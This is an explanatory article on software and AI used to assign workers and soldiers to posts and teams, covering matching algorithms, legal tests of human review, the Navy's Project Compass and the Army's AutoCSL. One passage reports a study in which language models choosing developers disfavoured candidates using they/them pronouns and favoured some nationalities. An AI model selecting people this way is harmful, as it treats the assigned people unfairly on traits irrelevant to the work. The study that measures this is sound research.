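# Accountability and audit when AI helps assign people to jobs and teams

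## How software helps assign people to jobs and teams

Assigning people to work means placing a particular person in a particular post, shift, task or team. A hospital does this when it draws up a nursing roster, a consulting firm does it when a client brings in a new project, and an armed force does it when an officer's tour of duty ends. For a long time, the tools were simple. The US Air Force managed its postings with coloured sticky notes on a whiteboard and later added spreadsheets, according to *Preference-Informed Matching in Job Assignment* (2021), part of a US National Academies study of how the service manages its people.

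Software now does much of the work of assigning people to jobs and teams. Researchers usually treat this as a branch of algorithmic management, a term coined in 2015 for the programs that direct drivers at the ride-hailing firms Uber and Lyft. Ordinary employers have since adopted similar tools. In 2025 the OECD published a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. About 90% of those in the United States said their firms had tools for instructing workers, a category that includes allocating schedules and activities, assigning clients and giving task instructions. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 69%, and the figure for Japan was 25%.

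These figures are a poor measure of AI in assignment, because they cover the whole group of tools, and the tools need not involve AI. A study for the European Commission, reported by Euronews (2025), found a much lower share, with a quarter of Europe's workplaces using algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers used to make. Differing definitions probably explain much of the gap. Among managers whose firms use such tools, 28% told the OECD that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, narrowly the most common concern.

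Employers and armed forces that use assignment software generally say that a person still decides. How much that person really decides depends on what the software has done beforehand and who else influences the result. The assigned person is the employee or soldier whom the placement affects, including one who ends up with no place. The decision-maker is whoever makes the final choice, such as a ward manager or a military assignments officer. The receiving unit is the ward, project or squadron that gets the person, and it often has its own preferences. The employer sets the rules that all of them work under. The vendor builds the software and may have chosen default settings that nobody at the employer has looked at. In a small firm, one manager may be the decision-maker, receiving unit and employer at once.

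### Five functions

One product may perform several functions, which affect people in different ways. Screening removes people from consideration before a decision-maker sees the list. For example, a program may drop every applicant without a licence, and the manager who receives the remaining names cannot tell from the list who was removed. Scoring gives a number to a person or, more usefully for assignment, to a person in a given post. The number may come from a formula, a supervisor's ratings or a model trained on past cases. Recommending means proposing a ranking or a placement, which takes effect only if a person acts on it.

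A manager can use screening, scores and recommendations for one post at a time. Two-sided matching and optimisation assign many people at once, so each person's result depends on everyone else's.

In two-sided matching, candidates rank the posts, units rank the candidates, and a procedure turns the rankings into placements. The best-known procedure is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In the version where candidates propose, every candidate applies to their first choice. Each unit provisionally holds the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others. Rejected candidates apply to their next choice, and each unit compares the new applicants with the person it is holding and keeps whichever it ranks highest. The placements become final when a round ends with no rejections.

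The outcome is stable, which means that no candidate and unit would both prefer each other to the match they got. Candidates can also list their true preferences, because ranking a popular post first does not hurt their chances of getting their second choice. American hospitals fill new doctors' first jobs this way, and some American cities have used the method to assign school places. However, the National Academies point out that a stable result may leave a group of candidates in posts they would all prefer to swap among themselves. For the Air Force, the rival offer that matters most comes from a private company, and matching within the service does not address that.

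Optimisation starts from a number that the employer wants to make as large as possible.

### The basic optimisation and the four technicians

Let s_ij be the score of person i in post j, and let x_ij equal 1 if person i takes post j and 0 if not. The software searches for the plan that maximises

Σ s_ij · x_ij, summed over all persons i and posts j,

on two conditions: each post takes exactly one person, and each person takes at most one post. Practitioners call this an integer program, because x_ij can only be a whole number.

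Suppose an employer has three posts, P1, P2 and P3, and four technicians, A, B, C and D, so one technician will not get a post. The table shows each technician's score in each post and the best plan in two situations.

| Technician | Score in P1 | Score in P2 | Score in P3 | Best plan, no further rules | Best plan, P1 requires a certificate that B lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 4 | P2 | P1 |
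| B | 8 | 5 | 3 | P1 | no post |
| C | 6 | 6 | 5 | no post | P2 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 6 | P3 | P3 |
| Total | | | | 22 | 21 |

There are 24 ways to fill the three posts. Without further rules, the best assignment puts B in P1, A in P2 and D in P3, for a total of 8 + 8 + 6 = 22, and C gets no post. A has the highest score for P1 but goes to P2 because nobody else scores above 6 there. Putting B in P1 instead of A loses one point in that post and gains two in P2.

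Now suppose P1 requires a safety certificate and, according to the personnel files, only B lacks it. The certificate is a hard constraint, a rule that no permitted assignment may break. A soft constraint is a preference that the system may override for a stated penalty. The certificate rule leaves 18 of the 24 plans. The best of them puts A in P1, C in P2 and D in P3, for a total of 9 + 6 + 6 = 21. B, who has the lowest score of the four in both P2 and P3, now has no post.

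A change to one field in one file has moved A to a different posting, removed B from a place and given C one. D is unaffected. The total has fallen by only one point, so a manager who watches the total will see nothing odd. If the entry is wrong, perhaps because B renewed the certificate last month and nobody updated the file, the solver's arithmetic is still correct. A and C have no reason to suspect that their postings depended on B's certificate record.

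The choice of function can matter as much as the data. Take the same scores, drop the certificate rule, and suppose that all four technicians want P1 most and P3 least, while each unit ranks them by score. Under deferred acceptance, everyone applies to P1, which goes to A. B, C and D then apply to P2, where C and D tie on 6 and both beat B. Whichever of them loses the tie-break applies to P3 and beats B there as well, so B gets no post even though nothing in the file counts against B. The plan worth 22 is not stable under these assumptions, because A and the unit at P1 would both have preferred to be matched with each other. An employer has to decide whether it cares more about the total or about such mutual preferences, and it makes that decision when it sets up or buys the system.

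Real scores are also rarely as simple as those in the table. According to the National Academies, a weight can reflect an airman's skills, the time since the last deployment and the urgency of the post, and every possible pairing of person and post can have its own weight. Matching 500 people to 500 posts can therefore involve up to 250,000 weights. The National Academies warn that such a system "can quickly become hard to audit" if nobody records how the weights were determined. They looked for a description at that level of detail for the algorithm the Air Force used to sort officers into specialties, but did not find one.

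### Why teams are harder

The formula assumes that A is worth 8 in P2 no matter who works in P1 and P3. In a team, this is often false. A second electrician adds little to a crew that already has one, and two excellent people who cannot work together may be worth less as a pair than either is alone. Research on team formation drops this assumption. *Profit-Driven Team Grouping in Social Networks* (2016) credits Lappas and colleagues with introducing a standard version of the problem in 2009, which involves choosing experts from a social network who together cover every skill a job needs and can communicate efficiently. In *Towards Realistic Team Formation in Social Networks based on Densest Subgraphs*, Rangapuram and Bühler (2015) allowed for conditions that a real manager would want, such as a designated leader, a limit on team size or members who are close to one another.

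Most of this work insists on covering every skill. Vombatkere, Gionis and Terzi (2025), in *Forming Coordinated Teams that Balance Task Coverage and Expert Workload*, give that up in order to spare the people who would otherwise carry the load. They count a skill as covered if at least one member of the team has it, and define the coverage of a task as the share of its required skills that the team covers. Their software then maximises

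F = λ · C − L_max,

where C is the coverage added up over all tasks, L_max is the number of tasks that the busiest person has, and λ is a weight that the user sets.

In one illustration, four experts face three tasks. Full coverage puts Charlie on all three, Bob and David on two each, and Alice on none. An alternative gives each expert one task but covers no task completely. With λ at 1, the full-coverage plan scores 3 for coverage minus 3 for Charlie's workload, or 0. If the alternative covered two-thirds of the skills in each task, it would score 2 − 1 = 1, and the full-coverage plan would score higher only if λ were above 2. Whoever sets λ therefore decides how much to overwork Charlie for the sake of more complete teams, and whether Alice gets any work.

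Vombatkere and colleagues represent how well experts get on by placing them on a graph, where a short distance between two people means they coordinate easily. Each team must have at least one member who is within a set distance of all the others.

Team formation is also harder to compute. Fast methods can solve the four-technician problem exactly, even with thousands of people. But Vombatkere and colleagues prove that their team formation problem is NP-hard with as few as two tasks, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that finds the best answer in every case, so practical systems use approximations. Atef Yekta, Bergman and Day (2018), in *On Finding Stable and Efficient Solutions for the Team Formation Problem*, write that organisations seldom treat team formation as a precise optimisation, partly because members interact with one another and have interests of their own.

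For the people being assigned, the practical difference is in the explanation they can get. C can learn that B and A were together worth more in P1 and P2. But someone left off a team may have no individual score that explains why, because their value to the team depended on which colleagues the software considered with them. If the software used an approximation, a better team that included them may also exist.

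### Where organisations use such systems

Shift scheduling is the most familiar case, and allocating work schedules comes first in the OECD's list of instruction tools. Project staffing is less settled. Maritan (2025) argues in *StaffPro* that existing software handles only a few aims, each of which someone must first write as a mathematical function, and that managers staff everything else by hand. He was proposing a replacement, so this may be a little harsh on the products in use.

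Almutairi (2025) writes in *Teaming in the AI Era* that teachers and employers form teams either manually or with fixed rules that match people on skills or availability, and that these methods rarely consider whom people want to work with. Almutairi's system proposes a team, asks users for feedback and adjusts the next proposal, balancing new combinations against ones users already liked. So far, Almutairi has tested the method only in an offline simulation that used personality traits in place of users' preferences.

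Armed forces have gone furthest towards matching on preferences, at least in their formal procedures. By 2021, officers and units in the US Air Force exchanged information and ranked each other through a Talent Marketplace. A deferred acceptance algorithm produced initial placements, which assignment teams then modified by hand. The quality of such matching depends on the lists submitted. The National Academies noted that in the Army's similar marketplaces, few soldiers submitted résumés and many units ranked only a handful of candidates. Both services may have changed their practice since.

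### What language models have added

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, have mainly allowed such systems to accept ordinary text as input. In Maritan's design, a supervisor can write an aim in plain words. The model takes a task description and the workers' profiles, and returns a score and a short justification for each worker. A separate scheduler, written in conventional code, enforces the constraints and searches for a good plan. Workers then accept or refuse their tasks. If no plan satisfies everyone, a supervisor may order a new plan or confirm one that some workers have refused.

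The same system also builds the profiles. It estimates skills and preferences from performance reviews, colleagues' feedback and the reasons workers give for turning a task down. In the example of the four technicians, the language model would fill in the score table and part of the personnel file. Misreading one sour remark from a colleague could then have a similar effect to the wrong certificate entry, but B would find it harder to disprove because there would be no certificate to produce. Maritan demonstrated the system on a simulated consulting firm, which does not show how it would treat real staff.

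He kept the scheduler separate because he expected a model that wrote the whole schedule itself to do poorly. Later tests support this. *ASTOR* (Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw, 2026) described 15 nurse-rostering problems in words to a recent Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the model wrote the roster directly, it never found the best one, and in 13 cases it broke a hard constraint or produced no roster. When the same model wrote code for a solver, nine rosters were optimal and the other six missed the optimum by one or two penalty points. Fifteen problems is a small sample, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

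*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested how well thirteen models write schedules without tools. The strongest, GPT-5.5, produced a valid schedule in 55.9% of 1,132 cases, and the average across models was 15.2%. Only 149 of the cases concern nurses, and most of the others are factory and project schedules, so the averages are a weak guide to staffing. The models averaged 97% on easy problems from a nurse-rostering competition and 1.7% on the hard ones.

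Listing the same rules in a different order changed how often five of the models broke them, by more than random variation would explain. This matters more than the earlier findings for anyone who must later account for a roster. GPT-5.5, which dates from April 2026, was not among the five, and newer models may well do better. For now, it is safer to let the model translate the request and have a solver do the search.

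A solver does not correct skewed scores. In *Once Upon a Team* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026), three inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek Chat) chose six software developers out of ten and gave each a task. The profiles came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. With all three models, candidates who listed they/them pronouns had less than a fifth of the selection odds of those who listed he/him, after the study adjusted for what candidates had written about their skills and experience. With two of the models, Brazilians also had roughly one and a half times the selection odds of comparable Americans.

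All three models are old. The 3,000 decisions also provide less information than 3,000 independent ones would, because each model was given the same hundred groups of candidates ten times. Still, the models were not instructed to consider pronouns or country. A manager who reviewed a single team of six would have had little chance of noticing the pattern, which is visible only across many decisions.

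## What it takes for a person to hold the decision

Decision authority is the formal right and the practical ability to settle an assignment, even against the system's advice. A ward manager whose contract gives her the last word on the roster has little practical ability to settle it if her software shows her only the finished version. A scheduler who knows how to edit the roster but is not allowed to lacks the formal right.

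Employers often say "a person decides" when the person has a weaker role than that. In mere approval, a plan needs a signature before it takes effect, but the signer has no realistic alternative. In supervision with a power to intervene, the plan takes effect unless somebody stops it. Military writers describe such a supervisor as "on the loop", and a person who must act before anything happens as "in the loop". Formal responsibility belongs to the person whose name is on the order, and a base commander may have it for hundreds of postings he has never looked at.

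One way to tell these apart is to ask what happens when the person falls ill. If the ward manager makes the decision, the roster is delayed, or a colleague works through it and may reach a different result. If she only approves it, a deputy signs and the same roster goes out. If she supervises, the roster goes out without her, along with any mistake she would have stopped. If she is only formally responsible, her absence has no effect on the roster.

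Any of these may be good enough for a rota of tea breaks. They become a problem when an employer claims more than it has arranged. In the previous section's example of four technicians, the certificate rule left B without a post. Suppose that B has in fact renewed the certificate, and that the employer tells B the operations manager made the decision. That is true in a useful sense only if the manager had relevant information, competence, time, the power to depart from the plan, and no penalty for doing so.

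### The five conditions

Relevant information means the facts that would change the result. Here, the manager needs to know that the certificate entry kept B out of P1, that the plan would change without that entry, and when somebody last checked it. The twelve scores and the total of 21 don't show any of this. B's complete personnel file wouldn't help either if the certificate appears on page 60 and nothing marks it as the reason for B's exclusion. Where a model is too complicated for anyone to identify the deciding fact, the manager can at least see the next-best plan and who would gain or lose under it.

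The manager also needs to know where the information came from. CNA (2022), a research organisation that designed an assignment algorithm for the Navy's enlisted sailors, proposed "synthetic preferences", which the software would infer from preferences that sailors and commands had already given. These could help in a marketplace where people rank only a few options. But a manager who reads that a sailor would like a post in San Diego should be able to see whether the sailor entered that preference or the software inferred it.

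Competence requires knowing both the work and the tool. A supervisor who has worked with B for ten years may not know whether the gap between an 8 and a 6 is meaningful, and the analyst who built the scores may not know that P1 involves live cables. They could hold the decision together if they talk to each other and one of them can act on what they discuss. If the employer combines their skills only on an organisation chart, neither of them knows both the work and the tool.

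Of the conditions for holding a decision, time is the easiest for an employer to remove without changing anyone's job description. A manager may be allowed to override any recommendation, but if she has an hour to review 120 names, she has thirty seconds for each. That is long enough to confirm that a name looks familiar, but not to call someone and ask about a certificate. But no employer could give her enough time to redo the software's work. Matching 500 people with 500 posts involves 250,000 pairings, which at thirty seconds each would take about 2,080 hours, or a full working year.

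A sensible reading of the time condition therefore requires enough time for at least one check that could change the result, in the cases that need it. The average time per name is a poor measure of this. If the manager spends ten seconds on each of 110 routine names, she has just over four minutes for each of the other ten, and can make her phone call. But someone has to choose those ten. If the software flags only the cases where its confidence is low, it will miss B, because its confidence about the certificate is high. A simple rule that everyone left without a post gets a closer look would have caught B.

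The Navy has run into the time problem in Full Power Navy, a programme that tries to persuade sailors who are thinking of leaving to stay. Nobody was approving assignments under it, but it shows how quickly a computer can produce more cases than people can consider. In the first version, the Navy's personnel command created cases in bulk, 124,650 of them for 120,484 sailors between January 2025 and April 2026, according to MyNavy HR, the service's personnel website. Staff then had to update the cases by hand. The website describes duplicate cases, routing errors, a lack of user training and a workload that made the arrangement "unsustainable". Under the second version, a sailor or the sailor's command has to ask for a case.

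A manager needs the power to change the inputs and ask for a new plan, as well as the power to reject the old one, because one person's place depends on everyone else's. Suppose the manager learns about B's certificate and puts B into P1. If the software swaps B for A and leaves the rest alone, the plan becomes B in P1, C in P2 and D in P3. The total falls from 21 to 8 + 6 + 6 = 20, and A, who has the highest score in two of the three posts, is left without one. If the manager can correct the file and run the search again, she gets the original plan worth 22, with A in P2 and C left out. A manager who could only make the swap would probably conclude that the software had been right about B.

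Human control of the process does not guarantee this power either. MeriTalk reports an example from Ben Kohlmann, now the assistant secretary of the Navy responsible for personnel. As a junior officer in Lemoore, California, he wanted to move to Virginia Beach, while a colleague in his squadron wanted to stay in Lemoore. The Navy's older assignment system gave each of them the posting the other wanted. People ran that system, but apparently none of them could or would swap the two postings.

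The last condition is that the person must not be penalized for departing from the advice. Lost time can be a penalty. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and overriding it requires a six-minute form, a manager with thirty seconds per name loses the time for twelve other people with each override. Blame can be a penalty too. After a bad placement, managers who followed the software may be able to blame it, while those who overrode it have to explain themselves. A cautious manager will soon learn that a mistake is safer if the software recommended it.

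Employers have good reason to ask managers to explain why they overrode a recommendation, because an unexplained override may be a way of giving a favourite a good post. It would be better to ask for short reasons for a sample of acceptances too, so that the extra work doesn't fall only on managers who disagree. Employers should also be careful with targets for how often managers override, since a low target discourages justified overrides and a high one leads to pointless ones.

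Hardly any manager probably met all five conditions before software arrived. An officer moving sticky notes around a whiteboard also lacked time and worked from old files. But the conditions are a test of an employer's claim that a manager makes the decision, and an employer that cannot meet them can honestly say that the software assigns people and a manager hears complaints. A more serious objection is that the conditions concern only what a person is able to do. Meeting them makes it fair to call the decision the manager's, but the decision may still be a poor one, because an able manager may accept bad advice or reject good advice. The next section covers experiments on reviewers that give reasons to worry about both.

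Agreement with the software doesn't show by itself that a manager is reviewing its recommendations. A manager who accepts 98 out of 100 may have checked them all and found two mistakes, or may have checked none. To tell which, an auditor has to know what she would have done if a recommendation she accepted had been wrong.

### Project Compass

The US Navy is a good case for testing the conditions because it has stated plainly who decides. Enlisted sailors apply for their next billet, or post, through MyNavy Assignment, an online marketplace that runs in cycles. An official called a detailer then makes the assignments. Before each cycle opens, a system called Project Compass emails sailors a list of billets that might suit them. MyNavy HR calls Project Compass the Navy's first data-driven engine for recommending billets.

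Compass gives every billet a match score based on the sailor's qualifications, experience and recorded preferences, together with other factors that MyNavy HR does not list. A sailor with high-confidence matches receives up to 14 recommendations, and one with low-confidence matches may receive as few as three. MyNavy HR does not define "confidence". The programme covers sailors in pay grades E-4 to E-9 during their first three rounds of applications, except those in a few specialities, such as musicians and nuclear-trained technicians.

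Sailors can apply for most or none of the billets that Compass recommends, and for billets it does not recommend. The Navy states that "all posting authority remains with your detailer," who makes the final choice.

Sailors, then, seem to have real power to depart from the advice, but their information is incomplete. Compass copies preferences before the cycle, so a sailor who updates them later gets no new list until the next one, although the new preferences do count in the match scores used during the application phase. Compass also leaves out several facts that can decide whether a posting is workable, including a relative's special needs, a spouse in the armed forces and a child's last years of high school. Detailers deal with those separately, which is a strong argument for keeping a person in charge. Because of these omissions, a sailor should not read a high match score as a judgement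 on the whole posting.

The Navy has described the detailer's right to decide but said much less about the detailer's ability to do so. Compass sends its advice to sailors, so it affects the detailer's choice mainly by changing who applies. If it steers forty sailors to one billet and none to another, the detailer keeps full authority over a pool of applications that Compass has already influenced. An override button would not help, because Compass gives the detailer no recommendation to override.

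Compass may also add to the detailer's workload. Rear Admiral Jeffrey Heames of Navy Personnel Command told Military Times that sailors who receive its recommendations make three applications each, compared with two for those who don't. For a detailer responsible for 200 sailors, that would mean 600 applications instead of 400. CNA had already said in 2022 that the Navy needed to measure the extra demand its marketplace policy placed on detailers. Heames did not say how much time a detailer has for each application, and without that figure nobody outside the Navy can tell whether detailers have time to use their authority.

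### What the Navy's two figures measure

Heames described the rise from two applications to three as an increase in participation, which he hoped would lead to better pairings. He did not explain how the Navy made the comparison. If it compared sailors who received the email with those who did not, the groups may already have differed, because Compass excludes some specialities and pay grades, and some specialities have few advertised billets. A list of suggestions could plausibly prompt an extra application, but the increase does not show that anyone got a better posting.

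Kohlmann has made a much larger claim, a 40% increase in the number of sailors staying for a second term. The claim, which he made at a conference, was about a "matching platform" that junior staff had built in Millington, Tennessee, the headquarters of Navy Personnel Command. MeriTalk and DefenseScoop's *Navy looking to expand AI-enabled pilot for talent management* both reported the speech, but neither named the platform. Kohlmann gave no baseline, comparison group or period. The share of sailors who stay could have risen from 50% to 70%, or from 10% to 14%. The 40% could also refer to the number who stay, which would rise if more sailors reached the end of their first term.

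The figure most likely refers to Compass or an early version of it. Kohlmann described software that, like Compass, emails sailors a list of suitable jobs, which they are free to ignore. But he spoke of ten jobs, while Compass sends between three and 14, and he told DefenseScoop that "a couple thousand" people had taken part, while Military Times reported that Compass was sending 10,000 to 15,000 emails. He may have been describing an earlier stage of the pilot.

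Full Power Navy is the other candidate, since it exists to keep sailors in the service, but its published results look different. Heames said that 20% more sailors were staying in the group it targeted, people with five to twenty years' service in specialities the Navy badly needs. Many of them are well past the end of a first term. The programme's count of sailors who changed their minds is over 3,200 in the April 2026 testimony of the Chief of Naval Personnel, Czerewko (2026), in *Military Department Personnel Chiefs*, and more than 3,600 on MyNavy HR. The larger count is about 3% of the sailors for whom the Navy opened cases. Czerewko told Congress about retention at some length but mentioned neither Compass nor a 40% increase, which is odd if the Navy considered the result established.

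Another reason for doubt is that Compass had been running for only about eight months when Heames spoke, a short time in which to observe many decisions about a second term. Sailors looking for their next billet may also be more likely to stay than sailors who have stopped looking, whether or not they get an email. Kohlmann said that the Navy would expand the pilot after it validated the results. Since the Navy generates the emails in bulk before each cycle, it could validate them fairly easily by withholding emails from a random group of eligible sailors and comparing that group with the rest a year later.

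How Compass weighs location should interest whoever runs that test. Heames said location is the most common reason sailors leave, yet MyNavy HR tells sailors who wanted the East Coast and were offered the West that Compass puts the quality of the match ahead of location alone.

### Stakes and influence

On paper, Compass has little direct influence over postings, but a posting matters a great deal to a sailor. RAND, an American research institute, has proposed that the Air Force control a system's influence on personnel decisions separately from the stakes of those decisions (Schulker, Walsh and colleagues, 2024, *Leveraging Machine Learning to Improve Human Resource Management*, the first volume of a series). The service would start with limited uses, then gradually increase either the influence or the stakes.

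A program that summarises officers' records for a board choosing people for a short course would have low stakes and modest influence. The same program could later serve a promotion board, which would raise the stakes, or start ranking officers for the short course, which would raise its influence. If the service raises only one of these at a time and the results get worse, it will have a fair idea why. Schulker and colleagues also want the Air Force to test each system for accuracy, fairness and explainability, and to publish the acceptable limits for different classes of use. They favour automatic summaries of written records as an early project.

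The scheme shows why a tool's name is a poor guide to how much care it needs. In an earlier RAND project, *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Improve Air Force Talent Management?*, Schulker, Lim and colleagues (2021) built a system that scores performance from the written narratives in personnel files. A mentor might use such a score to help decide what to discuss with an officer, or a board might use it to help decide whether that officer has a future in the service. The software would be the same in both cases, but a wrong score would do far more damage in the second.

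Influence is harder to regulate than stakes because the employer does not fully control it. Giving a manager thirty seconds per name instead of five minutes raises the system's influence, even if the software and policy stay the same. Better presentation can also raise it. Heames told Military Times that the Navy would like to add material tailored to each sailor, such as charts of promotion prospects and expected pay. Sailors would still be free to ignore the recommendations, but fewer might do so.

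An employer can estimate how much the software influences managers by asking them to write down their own choice in a sample of cases before they see its recommendation. Suppose a manager's first choice differs from the software's in 20 cases out of 100, and she switches to the software's choice in 15 of those 20. The software then has a large influence on her when they disagree, even though her first choice matched its recommendation in the other 80 cases. A high rate of switching may only mean that the advice is good, but an employer that finds one should stop describing the software as a minor aid.

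In the fifth volume of the RAND series, *Machine Learning-Enabled Recommendations for the Air Force Officer Assignment System*, Calkins, Graham and colleagues (2024) apply this cautious approach to officers' postings. Officers and units rank each other in the Air Force's Talent Marketplace, but officers may misjudge what a post will do for their careers, those who own the posts may face long lists of candidates, and the preferences of both may not serve the Air Force. Calkins and colleagues propose separate recommendations based on the officer's development, performance in the post and job satisfaction, which they consider easier to build than one overall recommendation for each officer.

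Separate themes should also help the decision-maker. If one post is better for an officer's development and another would suit the officer more, someone has to choose between the two aims, and the choice is visible. With a single score, the choice would be settled by weights that the assignment team might never see. People supply information at many points in the proposed design, which Calkins and colleagues describe as adding to human decisions rather than automating them.

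RAND also acknowledges that most officers, units and assignment teams may not need personalised recommendations yet, because a single cycle does not offer them that many options. It sees the larger benefit in a system where the Air Force would select officers to move according to their development needs. At present, the Air Force finds places for a group it has already selected. The change could be a real improvement, but in RAND's own terms it would raise the stakes, because the software's advice would start to affect who has to move as well as where they go.

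### How the law tests human involvement

Several laws treat decisions made by software differently from those made by a person, usually by giving the affected person more rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and those to which the person has explicitly consented.

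European data protection authorities do not accept that one click by a manager takes a decision outside Article 22, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. Under their guidelines, revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to redraft Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are lawful. The wording discussed here predates any such change.

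The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court reasoned that people would otherwise get no explanation of their scores, because the bank could not give one and the agency, which could, would not have to if it had made no decision.

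The reasoning applies fairly naturally to a vendor that scores workers for an employer, although the case concerned credit and the court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The SCHUFA test concerns how much the score determines the result in practice, while the five conditions concern what the reviewer could have done. A careful manager with time, knowledge and the freedom to overrule the scores might still follow good ones in nearly every case. Her employer would have a better defence than one whose managers click through the list, but it could still lose under SCHUFA.

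In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to the management of workers, in cases drivers had brought against the ride-hailing firms Uber and Ola. Uber said its staff had reviewed its decisions to close drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. The court found this review was not much more than a symbolic act, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. An employer that relies on human review may therefore have to prove that its reviewers were competent. The court also found that the automated allocation of rides significantly affected drivers, so giving people less work can be serious even if nobody loses a job.

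California has the most explicit definition of human involvement. The state privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. The rules cover software that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, including the allocation of work to employees. Software falls outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. The manager with thirty seconds per name has the authority and perhaps the knowledge, but it would be hard to argue that she analyses the output.

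The EU's AI Act sets its rules by type of system. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that employers use "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". This covers a tool that assigns people by inferred personality, but probably not a rota built only on availability. It is less clear whether it covers a tool that uses skill scores. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, and scoring someone's performance at work is a standard example of profiling. If people typed in the scores and the rules, the solver in the four-technician example may not be an AI system under the Act, because the definition depends on a system's ability to infer how to produce its outputs. It would count as one if a language model wrote the scores.

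Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse what it produces. Another article requires employers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties do not bind employers yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect six days earlier. The duties will now apply to high-risk systems used in employment from 2 December 2027.

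A narrower law, the EU's Platform Work Directive, comes closest to covering all five conditions. It applies to firms such as Uber that organise work through apps, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It requires these firms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions, and protects those staff from dismissal or discipline for doing that job, including overriding the software.

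| Condition | GDPR guidelines | California | AI Act | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | All relevant data | The output and other relevant information | The system's limits and the meaning of its output | Not stated |
| Competence | Required | Must know how to interpret and use the output | Competence and training | Competence and training |
| Time | Not stated | Implied by the duty to analyse | Only "support" | Sufficient staff |
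| Power to depart | Authority to change the decision | Authority to make or change the decision | Ability to disregard, override or reverse | Authority to override |
| No penalty | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Protection from dismissal and discipline |

Lawmakers have paid most attention to competence and authority, which an employer can document with a training certificate and a job description. Time and freedom from penalty depend on how the employer runs the office day to day, and most of these laws omit or only hint at them. An employer could therefore satisfy most of the wording and still have a manager who never changes the AI's recommendations.

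These tests mostly don't apply to armed forces, because California's rules cover businesses and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Navy's statement about its detailers is therefore a matter of its own policy. The Navy could support the statement by publishing how many applications each detailer handles, how long detailers spend on each application, and how often they choose someone other than the sailor with the highest match score.

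## Screening, overrides and whether reviewers catch errors

A reviewer who receives a list of names from screening software can remove an unsuitable person far more easily than she can restore a suitable one the software dropped. The unsuitable person's name is in front of her, usually with a file attached. To find someone who was dropped, she has to suspect that a name is missing, find out who was eligible, get their files and compare them with those of the people on the list. She has the formal authority to do this, but unless she goes looking, she has no practical authority over the people who were dropped.

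The search also takes a lot of time. Suppose that 1,000 officers are eligible for a course and the software invites 200 of them. At ten minutes a file, checking the 200 invitations takes about 33 hours, and checking the other 800 officers takes about 133 more. An employer that bought the software to save time is unlikely to check the other 800.

Wrongly dropping someone also leaves little evidence, because a suitable officer who never gets a place on the course has no result to show the mistake. An unsuitable officer who gets a place may do badly, and somebody will notice. An employer that judges its software by how well the invited officers perform could therefore see good figures every year while rejecting suitable people.

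### AutoCSL

The US Army uses software to screen officers for one of the most important steps in their careers, commanding a battalion of several hundred soldiers. Officers who want a battalion command first need an invitation to the Command Assessment Program, five days of cognitive, physical, spoken and written assessments that senior leaders use in deciding who gets a command. Boards of senior officers used to travel to Fort Knox, Kentucky, and read files to decide whom to invite. The Army ran a pilot to find out whether an algorithm could replace that step, Federal News Network reported, and began using the algorithm in the summer of 2023.

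According to the Army's own account, *Army Human Resources Command uses machine learning algorithm to generate invitations* (McClure, 2023), producing the invitations used to take six to eight weeks, from board review to the commanding general's approval. With the algorithm in place of eight selection boards, the process took less than 18 hours and produced about as many invitations as before.

The staff called the algorithm AutoCSL, after the Army's centralized selection list for command. Its designers explained how it works in DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations*. It uses three parts of an officer's evaluation reports. One is a short free-text comment by the senior rater, a superior who compares the officer with others of the same rank. The other two are the boxes that the senior rater and the immediate rater tick to categorize the officer. A senior rater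 can put no more than 49% of officers in the top box, which makes that rating informative.

AutoCSL is a random forest, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees into one score. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the input. The team trained it on about 300,000 past evaluations. They chose a fairly simple kind of model so that staff could see why a report had received its score. AutoCSL's score was within half a point of the human score for 96.4% of evaluations.

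That is close agreement, but the figure covers single evaluations, and an officer's invitation depends on several. If an officer has ten evaluations and scores that are off by more than half a point occur at random, the chance that all ten are within half a point is 0.964 to the tenth power, or about 69%. About three in ten officers would therefore have at least one score that was further off. For most of them this would make no difference, because the other nine scores would outweigh it. It would harm officers near the cut-off and anyone whose scores were off in the same direction each time.

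The figure also depends on the assumption that the earlier reviewers were correct. Colonel Kristin Saling, who directed the Army team, said that when she and her colleagues looked into large disagreements between the model and a reviewer, they sometimes found that the reviewer had been harsh and the model's score was fairer.

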